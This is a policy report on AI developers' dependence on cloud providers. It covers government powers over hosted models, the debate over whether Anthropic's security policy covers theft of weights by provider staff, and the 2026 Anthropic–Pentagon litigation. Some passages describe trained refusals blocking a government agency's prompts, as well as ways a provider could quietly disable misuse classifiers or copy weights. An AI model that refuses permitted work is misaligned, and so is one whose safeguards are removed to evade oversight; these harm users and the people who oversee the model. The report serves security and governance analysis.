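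Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, soon after staff of Senator Joe Lieberman asked the company about it. WikiLeaks had just begun publishing secret US diplomatic cables. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said that WikiLeaks had violated its terms of service. Both the political pressure and the violation may have been real, and outsiders cannot tell which one led Amazon to act.

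A government can also remove safeguards directly through its procurement contracts. A January 2026 Defense Department memo required the department's AI contracts to include, within 180 days, a clause allowing "any lawful use." A company that agrees to such a clause gives up its restrictions by contract, so it has no government order to challenge.

Customers have some protection from informal government pressure on their providers. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their speech. The case concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. But weeks later, the Court rejected a lawsuit over officials' contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not adequately linked their injuries to those contacts or shown that they would probably be harmed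 again. An AI developer could also struggle to link its loss of service to government pressure if its provider gave a commercial reason for dropping it.

The table compares the provider's three powers, and informal pressure to use them, mainly under US law.

| Power | Legal basis | Tested in court? | Would the customer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Warrants, other disclosure orders and intelligence directives | Yes for email; apparently not for model weights | Often in criminal cases, unless a judge forbids notice; not for intelligence orders |
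| Change | Possibly the All Writs Act, surveillance-assistance duties or the Defense Production Act; in Britain, technical capability notices | Barely; the Apple cases of 2016 settled nothing, and the British case is pending | Probably not, unless the provider openly withdraws a feature |
| Stop | Sanctions, laws against hosting a named service, or the provider's own terms | The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law; sanctions on cloud customers are largely untested | Yes, though perhaps not the real reason |
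| Any of these, under informal pressure | None needed if the provider agrees and its contract permits the action | Rarely; the customer must usually prove coercion | It might notice the result but not the pressure |

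## How far do AI developers' safeguards depend on their cloud providers?

The biggest AI developers sell their models partly through large cloud providers. For instance, a bank that already uses AWS can rent Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Arrangements like this usually put a working copy of the model on the provider's machines and can leave the provider in charge of some of the safeguards around it.

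### Who does what on each cloud

| Model and cloud | Who runs the machines that hold the weights | Who is responsible for misuse safeguards | Whose staff may read prompts | Who grants exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Anthropic sets the classifier rules; AWS stores some traffic for abuse checks | AWS's, for models that require human review | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Anthropic sets the classifier rules | Google's, under its usual access rules | Anthropic |
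| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, at launch in 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS stores flagged traffic for abuse checks | AWS's, for models that require human review | AWS handles requests to store nothing |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google's | Google |

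AWS has long said that Bedrock runs each developer's models in accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot access. Anthropic therefore gives AWS a copy of Claude's weights and relies on AWS to run it as agreed.

Anthropic still sets most of the rules for Claude. In its 2025 plan, it wrote that its misuse classifiers and its rules about which users can be exempt from them are consistent across clouds. It did not say which company operates the classifiers on each cloud. On Bedrock, they presumably run on machines that AWS controls.

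Anthropic vets the users who can skip its classifiers. In February 2026 it reported that one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for classified US government networks, did not require the classifiers. The remaining exemptions covered a few hundred people. Cloud providers have no official say in these decisions, but the software that applies them may run on the providers' machines.

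When Microsoft Foundry began offering Claude in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation described the model as running on Anthropic's own infrastructure, with Microsoft handling access and billing. This kept the weights away from Microsoft, but Anthropic rents much of its infrastructure from other large cloud providers.

OpenAI has given Microsoft a much larger role. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, reviews flagged prompts and decides which customers are exempt from that review. It also has little reason to steal the models, because an agreement announced in October 2025 gave it rights to use them through 2032.

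Google develops Gemini and owns the cloud that runs it, so Gemini's safeguards don't depend on an outside provider. But this also means there is no second company that might notice or object if Google's management decided to weaken a safeguard, and a government would need to pressure only one company.

### Who reads the prompts on Bedrock

The rules for Claude on Bedrock changed in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. To use the model, customers had to let AWS keep their prompts and share them with Anthropic. According to Securosis, a security research firm, AWS said that the data left AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic said that it stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis pointed out that both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where AWS stored it.

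AWS now calls the sharing option "legacy". AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models. AWS's own staff do this review, and AWS does not share the content with the developer. However, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reported in September that AWS's terms still required customers to opt in before their content could go to Anthropic for abuse detection. AWS may not have updated its terms to match the product.

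AWS also stores prompts and answers for automated checks. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most of OpenAI's models, it keeps only those that classifiers flag, and eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for an exemption.

There is a reasonable safety case for keeping this data. Anthropic argues that a hacking campaign or an attempt to develop a bioweapon may consist of many requests that each look harmless, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also says it has caught people using stolen accounts to attack the accounts' owners, in several cases only by looking at many requests over time.

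Keeping the review inside AWS protects customers' privacy from Anthropic, and many customers will prefer it. But it also makes Anthropic less likely to notice if AWS misses or ignores misuse.

Anthropic also needs AWS's help to withdraw a model from Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reported that on June 12, days after the launch, Anthropic cited a US export control directive and asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would depend on each provider to shut off access and delete its own copy of the model.

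### Habryka's argument about weight security

In November 2025 Habryka argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own security commitments. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic had promised to protect its strongest models against "corporate espionage teams", among other attackers.
2. Claude was available in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, so its weights were probably in many ordinary data centers.
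3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team might alter access logs, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the model started on a different machine.
4. A competent team with that much access could read the weights from a machine's memory, where they have to be in usable form while the model runs.
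5. Anthropic therefore could not protect the weights from espionage teams at its own providers.

The promise was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. It set out AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a group of stricter protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy also required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the same security criteria.

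For the fourth and most technical step, Habryka cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which describes protections that he believed most data centers lacked. One commenter replied that AWS's Nitro gives operators no way to reach customer data, and that standing next to a server is different from having access to its data. This is a good answer to the suggestion that an executive could log in, but a weaker one to the possibility that a team could tamper with the hardware, because NCC Group's review of Nitro did not assess physical security.

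Habryka was less sure about Microsoft. He assumed that launching Claude on Foundry had put its weights in many Microsoft data centers, and he suspected that this exposed them to more kinds of attackers. If Anthropic described Foundry accurately, this part of his argument was probably wrong at the time.

He did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless. He thought it was reasonable for Anthropic not to defend against major US competitors yet, but that it should make this clear in the policy. His main concern was whether outsiders could rely on the policy's promises.

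### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all the company's deployments, including those in the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners.

This is consistent with Anthropic's published requirements for its partners, which include insider-threat protections, audit logs, multi-party code review and access approval for model deployments. These measures should make theft considerably harder for one dishonest engineer but would do less to stop a provider's management.

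Habryka asked Clinton about theft backed by a provider's executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that a May 2025 change to the policy, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, gave a similar answer in public. He said the same change had put the scenario outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that a hyperscaler's executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. For the models of the time, he worried mainly about individual terrorists or small groups, and he did not think theft by a cloud provider would add much to that risk, though he said it could with more capable AI.

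Clinton's and Karnofsky's replies are compatible but offer different kinds of reassurance, since a company can apply the same protections in every data center and still have no protection against the people who run one of them.

### Who counts as an insider

In a footnote, Anthropic classed insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or could ask for temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so any engineer with the right permissions would qualify.

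Anthropic's promise to resist outside attackers covers an espionage team at Amazon or Google, unless its policy counts cloud providers' staff as insiders. In that case, the policy excludes many of the people best placed to steal the weights.

Habryka guessed that counting cloud providers' staff would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group. He and the readers he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed, and said that more of the people who met the definition were probably inside Anthropic than outside it.

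The two were using different definitions. Karnofsky had meant people with *authorized access to the weights*, and he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had it. The policy refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which could include many more people. Karnofsky said he was "not sure (even after asking around)" why Anthropic had worded it that way.

His narrower definition makes the exclusion easier to defend, but it also brings back Habryka's original objection. Most data center managers presumably have no authorization to access Claude's weights, so the exclusion would not apply to them. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but said he was not personally confident of this. Habryka later lowered his estimate to hundreds of people, or possibly only tens, with both the opportunity and a motive.

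Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral third party would prefer his reading of the policy. The text gives him some support:

- The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", in a list that names corporate espionage teams separately.
- Anthropic justified the exclusion partly by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. That sounds like a description of its own staff.

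Karnofsky pointed out that a US government definition of "insider" seemed closer to his reading. Security specialists often use the word for anyone with authorized access, including contractors. Still, someone reading the policy in 2025 would probably not have guessed that it might exclude a Google executive.

The exclusion could also weaken the protection against criminal groups that Anthropic's policy promised. Another commenter noted that hackers often break in by taking over an insider's account. If an engineer at a cloud provider can access the weights, a criminal group that steals the engineer's credentials may be able to access them too.

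### Would a hyperscaler try it?

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of stealing a customer's model, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He offered no data for either number, and there is no public evidence that a hyperscaler has ever attempted such a theft.

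The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought the idea was absurd. He argued that the theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft's business would far exceed any gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had committed fraud in its emissions tests with less to gain.

Habryka also described a situation in which theft might look profitable. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and that stealing the weights would raise its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value on average (0.3 × 0.1). If Microsoft had a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable unless getting caught cost more than 30% of the company's value.

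This calculation leaves out several deterrents. Executives fear prison more than a company's share price reflects, and many of the employees they would need might refuse or report them. A hyperscaler that stole from one customer would also lose the trust of the others. A provider therefore seems unlikely to steal weights on its own initiative, but theft could become more likely if models became much more valuable, or if a government asked for the weights and offered legal protection.

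Using several clouds increases the risk of theft, because any one provider could leak a copy. If each of *k* providers independently has a probability *c* of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ

If each of three providers independently has a 2% chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 5.9%. But using three providers would also make it much harder for one company to shut the developer down. The more a developer fears theft relative to being cut off, the fewer providers it would want.

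### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic did not clear up the ambiguity in the months after this exchange, although Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification or revision. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again included corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop and excluded insiders with access to systems that process weights. It did not say whether a cloud provider's staff counted as insiders.

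The same report lists ten security controls, some of which seem to depend on the cloud provider. For example, Anthropic uses "cloud-native policy enforcement" to keep weights out of unapproved storage, and it rejects sensitive requests that come from outside approved networks. Both measures would hinder a thief with a stolen password, but not someone who controls the software that enforces them.

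Anthropic rewrote its policy that month and has revised it several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains no rule about provider staff. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry:

- **Anthropic's own plan.** For the risk that AI helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.
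- **Recommendations for the industry.** Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This includes a developer's own chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic does not explicitly extend its recommendation about insiders to a cloud provider's executives, although it would be natural to do so because they may be able to access the same machines. It does say that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer could presumably leave them out of its threat model, but this would make sense only if the regime could detect or deter theft by its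 members.

According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the threats its security covers, and said no frontier AI developer could yet stop them. Anthropic warned that its exposure was growing as it added computing capacity from providers with uneven security. It also expected theft to become more attractive as it closed off easier ways to misuse or copy its models. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten security controls, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those caveats concern cloud providers.

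### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
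| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

ASL-3 seems to fall somewhat short of SL3 because it doesn't cover threats from the insiders with the most access. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for two more dangerous capabilities: developing new chemical or biological weapons, and automating the work of large research teams.

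A hostile cloud provider does not fit neatly on this scale. RAND ranks attackers largely by skill and resources, and most of them have to break in, but a provider already owns the data center and administers the machines. A developer could therefore reach SL4 against a foreign intelligence agency and still be exposed to its own cloud provider.

RAND recommends keeping copies of a model's weights in a small number of tightly controlled systems, which is hard for a developer that sells the model through several clouds in many regions. It also recommends confidential computing to protect the weights while the model runs, but in a rented data center the provider would normally have to install the necessary hardware.

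Reaching SL5 would require much more from whoever builds the data center. RAND suggested physical limits on how fast data can leave, completely isolated networks for research and training, and new hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers. It thought these measures could take about five years to develop. It also thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. A developer worried about pressure from its own government would then rely on that government for protection.

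By April 2026 Anthropic had begun work on this level of security through what it calls "moonshot" research projects, which it says explore unconventional defenses against the world's best-resourced attackers. These projects do not show that a rented data center can meet SL5 today.

### Removing a safeguard without stealing the model

The debate over Anthropic's policy was about theft, but a provider that runs a model may be able to disable the safeguards around it without stealing the weights. Limits on outgoing data would not stop this, because the weights would stay on the provider's servers. Anthropic's two-person approval might not stop it either, since nobody would have to ask Anthropic for access.

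According to rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking abilities, and it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block a broader range of requests. Someone who could turn off Fable 5's additional classifiers would get something close to Mythos 5.

The model would still refuse some requests because of its training. But users have found many ways around such refusals, which is why Anthropic added classifiers. A provider with access to the weights could also retrain the model to refuse less, although that would take more work and expertise than changing a setting.

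An accident at Anthropic shows how long a missing safeguard can go unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages with it this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces the problem to a single setting meant for internal use, which also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

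Anthropic later had another model search the saved conversations. Apart from traffic from Anthropic's own teams and deliberate safety tests, the search found 62 high-risk conversations. Staff read all of them and found no clearly concerning misuse.

No cloud provider caused this failure, and Anthropic could investigate because it had kept the conversations. If a provider deliberately changed a similar setting on its own machines, Anthropic might have no record to search.

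A developer could check for this by signing up as an ordinary customer and sending requests that the classifiers should block. This test would probably reveal a classifier that had stopped working for everyone, but it would miss one that the provider had switched off for a few chosen accounts, such as those of a government agency. To catch that, the developer would need to see those accounts' traffic or have reliable evidence of which software was handling it.

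## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In early 2026 the US Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the defense secretary told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Those contractors include the cloud providers that host Anthropic's models. The court records from Anthropic's lawsuits show in unusual detail who controls an AI model once its developer has delivered it to a government. Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the limits.

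### Two limits on the use of Claude

Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The relationship seems to have gone well at first. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

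The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted a contract that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without a human making the decision.

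Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He defended the weapons ban on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That argument could stop applying as models improve. The surveillance argument is partly a judgment about what the law should say, so it was likely to annoy a government customer more.

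According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, or to have autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". So the dispute seems to have been mostly about who would decide how the military could use Anthropic's models, rather than about a use the department had planned.

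### The threats and the order

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

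These threats are hard to reconcile. The label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, while the act is for goods and services that national defense needs. Lin later treated the contradiction as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage. More charitably, the department may have badly wanted a model as good as Claude without depending on a supplier that could set conditions.

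Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

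The formal designation was much narrower than the ban in Hegseth's post. A letter that Anthropic received on March 4 excluded the company from supplying products or services for the department's national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. The department then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But these documents did not withdraw the broader ban.

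### Why the order reached the clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military and offer Claude to their other customers. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have made each of them choose between the military and Anthropic. "Any commercial activity" would cover both selling Claude to a bank and renting Anthropic the machines on which it trains and runs its models. Anthropic could survive without government customers, but it would have great difficulty operating without any of these three companies.

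The ban would also have affected ordinary companies. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) first blocked it in March, Judge Lin gave the example of a company that used Claude to run its customer service chatbot. Under the ban, that company could not have been a defense contractor, no matter what it sold to the military.

The major cloud providers responded in early March, after the formal letter arrived. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Defense Department. Google said it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Amazon said AWS customers could keep using Claude for workloads that did not involve the department.

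All three had commercial reasons to prefer this narrow reading, but it was probably also correct. The letter relied on section 3252 of the US military code, which lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. The department's regulations exempt equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally, and the section does not let the secretary forbid contractors to deal with a company altogether. The government eventually conceded that the wider ban had no statutory basis, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote.

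But the providers could not be sure of that in March. At a hearing that month, the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against the ban and said the department would "take action as needed". As Lin pointed out in the order, the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban by quietly declining to give the providers new contracts.

Some companies were more cautious than the hyperscalers. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In a brief supporting Anthropic, industry trade associations (2026) described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and confusion about products that already contained work done with Claude. Anthropic estimated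 that the full measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction of March 26 suspended the measures before anyone could test that estimate.

For those few weeks, Anthropic's access to computing and to much of its market depended on how three military contractors interpreted a social media post, and they interpreted it in Anthropic's favor. A provider with less money at stake in Anthropic, or more at stake in the military, might have decided it was safer to cut Anthropic off.

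### What Anthropic could see and control

The department's written case for the label was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, and the government offered no evidence against their description of the technology:

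- Anthropic only provides the model, either to the department or to one of its main contractors. Once they have deployed it, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down.
- A deployed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
- Cloud providers and the department test each new model before the department approves it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests.
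- Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts.

Lin also compared the safeguards on Claude Gov with those on the commercial version.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Anthropic also trains this version, but tailors it to national security users |
| Monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts; Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene |
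| Usage policy | Forbids certain uses | Forbids fewer uses; Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it |

The order calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" for the department's work. Anthropic can't directly see how the department uses Claude, so it might not know if someone broke the contract.

The evidence for all this comes from Anthropic's executives, and a fact can count as undisputed in a lawsuit simply because the other side did not contest it. But the government had been using Claude since 2024, and if it knew of a way Anthropic could interfere, it had strong reason to show it. Instead, it changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government later said that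 Anthropic's access to deployed models was not its "true concern", and that it feared Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

This fear is harder to dismiss, because nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and determine everything it will do, and tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new model and had not explained why its own testing would be inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so the argument depended on whether the government trusted Anthropic.

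Lin's findings cover only Anthropic's access, not that of the companies whose machines ran Claude. Those companies presumably kept their usual powers to change or stop it. Michael's memo therefore focused on interference by Anthropic, which probably had less ability to interfere than any of them.

The arrangement protected the department from its AI developer quite well. The department could give Claude secret documents and use it to plan an operation without worrying that Anthropic would read the documents or switch the model off. But the arrangement also left Anthropic unable to enforce its safeguards on the department's systems. If an analyst had used Claude to search millions of Americans' messages, the monitor might have recorded high risk scores, but Anthropic would not have seen them. It would have had to learn about the search from a leak or an investigation, and then sue or refuse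 to supply the next model.

### The argument over a vendor's veto

The government mainly argued that a vendor should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. This is a serious democratic concern, because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander should not need a company's permission to do something the law allows.

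Michael also said that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If this is accurate, officers understandably disliked the idea, since they might have had to wait for a vendor's approval during a missile attack.

Anthropic and its supporters replied in several ways. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Lin noted that the phone call was an offer to relax a limit, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in the department's decisions. An Anthropic executive had once questioned Claude's use in an operation, but before the department acted, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

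The word "veto" also exaggerates Anthropic's power. A veto normally stops something from happening, but Anthropic could not stop the department from using a deployed model however it liked. Anthropic had a contractual promise, which it might have been able to ask a court to enforce afterward.

The most practical reply to the veto argument is that the department could buy a different model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor, and Lin agreed that it was free to switch. The veto argument is a good reason for the department not to buy Claude, but it does not justify requiring Amazon to stop selling Claude to hospitals.

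This reply is weaker if very few companies make models that are good enough. If they all insisted on the same limits, the department could not switch to another supplier, and the companies would in effect be setting military policy. In February, Hegseth said he had many other vendors, which suggests the department was not in that position.

The government also argued that ordinary purchasing rules could not address the use of Claude in a contractor's product. The problem is real, since a department that stops buying Claude may still receive software that depends on it. But Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

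### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had based the formal designation on two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. This is why one court could strike down the label while another upheld it.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims about section 3252, Hegseth's post and Trump's order:

- **Free speech.** Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memo said the risk had increased partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The usage limits themselves had been in place for two years without causing concern.
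- **Due process.** The government gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond before it acted. Anthropic could easily have corrected the memo's mistake about its access to deployed models.
- **The statute.** Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that it is aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not one. The department had also skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures would not work.

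Lin thought the government's conduct undermined its case. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model Mythos in sensitive areas.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling does not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts.

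On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the label under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Neomi Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk in the department's information systems, whether the department or a contractor had installed it.

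The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority rejected this argument by reading "manipulate" to mean skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

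Henderson reached the opposite conclusion using the same methods of interpretation and the act's history. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor would be a risk whenever it was willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed briefs supporting Anthropic, shares this worry.

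Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the law, since words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest what kind of manipulation Congress had in mind. But the majority also had a reason that does not depend on dictionary definitions, which is that courts usually defer to the military on security risks. The judges doubted that they could assess this one better. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The court had already refused to suspend the label in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

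The rulings differ partly because of the statutes, since the 2018 act is not limited to adversaries. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

For now, the cloud providers can still host Claude for civilian customers, because Lin's ruling blocks the contractor ban. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems, including those a cloud provider runs for it.

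Both results could change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to a different appeals court, which paused that case until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August ruling.

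### Refusals trained into the model

Training is the one safeguard that can keep working after a developer loses all access to its model. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a request, the tendency to refuse is in the weights, so it works without a connection to Anthropic, even on a classified network.

A 2025 incident shows how such refusals might affect a government customer. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The commercial version has separate filters as well as trained refusals, and Lin does not identify which caused the problem. Either way, a safeguard inside the product blocked some of the agency's prompts, which the usage policy on Claude Gov could not do.

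Anthropic's two limits would be difficult to enforce this way. Mass surveillance consists largely of ordinary tasks, such as translating a message or matching two names, and the content of one message may not show whether it is part of a single investigation or one of ten million being processed. When a model is asked to identify a truck in a photograph, the request may not indicate whether a person will check the answer before anyone fires. Training could block the most obvious requests, but an operator who divided up the work could probably avoid many refusals. Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means suggests that Claude Gov did not dependably refuse these uses.

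The customer can also respond. The department tests each model before approving it, so it could notice the refusals and reject the model or ask for another version.

Trained refusals also resemble the sabotage that the government said it feared. Its lawyers warned that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behavior in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". A hidden refusal to help with surveillance would fit that description. If Anthropic disclosed the refusal, it would have a good defense under Lin's reading of section 3252, which is about covert acts. It would have less protection under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act, because refusing a lawful request is a way to "decline to allow" it. On that reading, a developer could increase its legal risk by replacing a contractual promise with an effective safeguard.

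## Can a customer keep its encryption keys out of the provider's reach?

A cloud provider that has an encrypted file but not the key cannot read the file or give anyone else a readable copy. Customers can arrange this for stored data by keeping an encryption key in a system the provider does not control. This is strong protection against an order to hand over stored files. It protects an AI model in use much less, because the machine that runs the model needs the decrypted weights.

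### Envelope encryption

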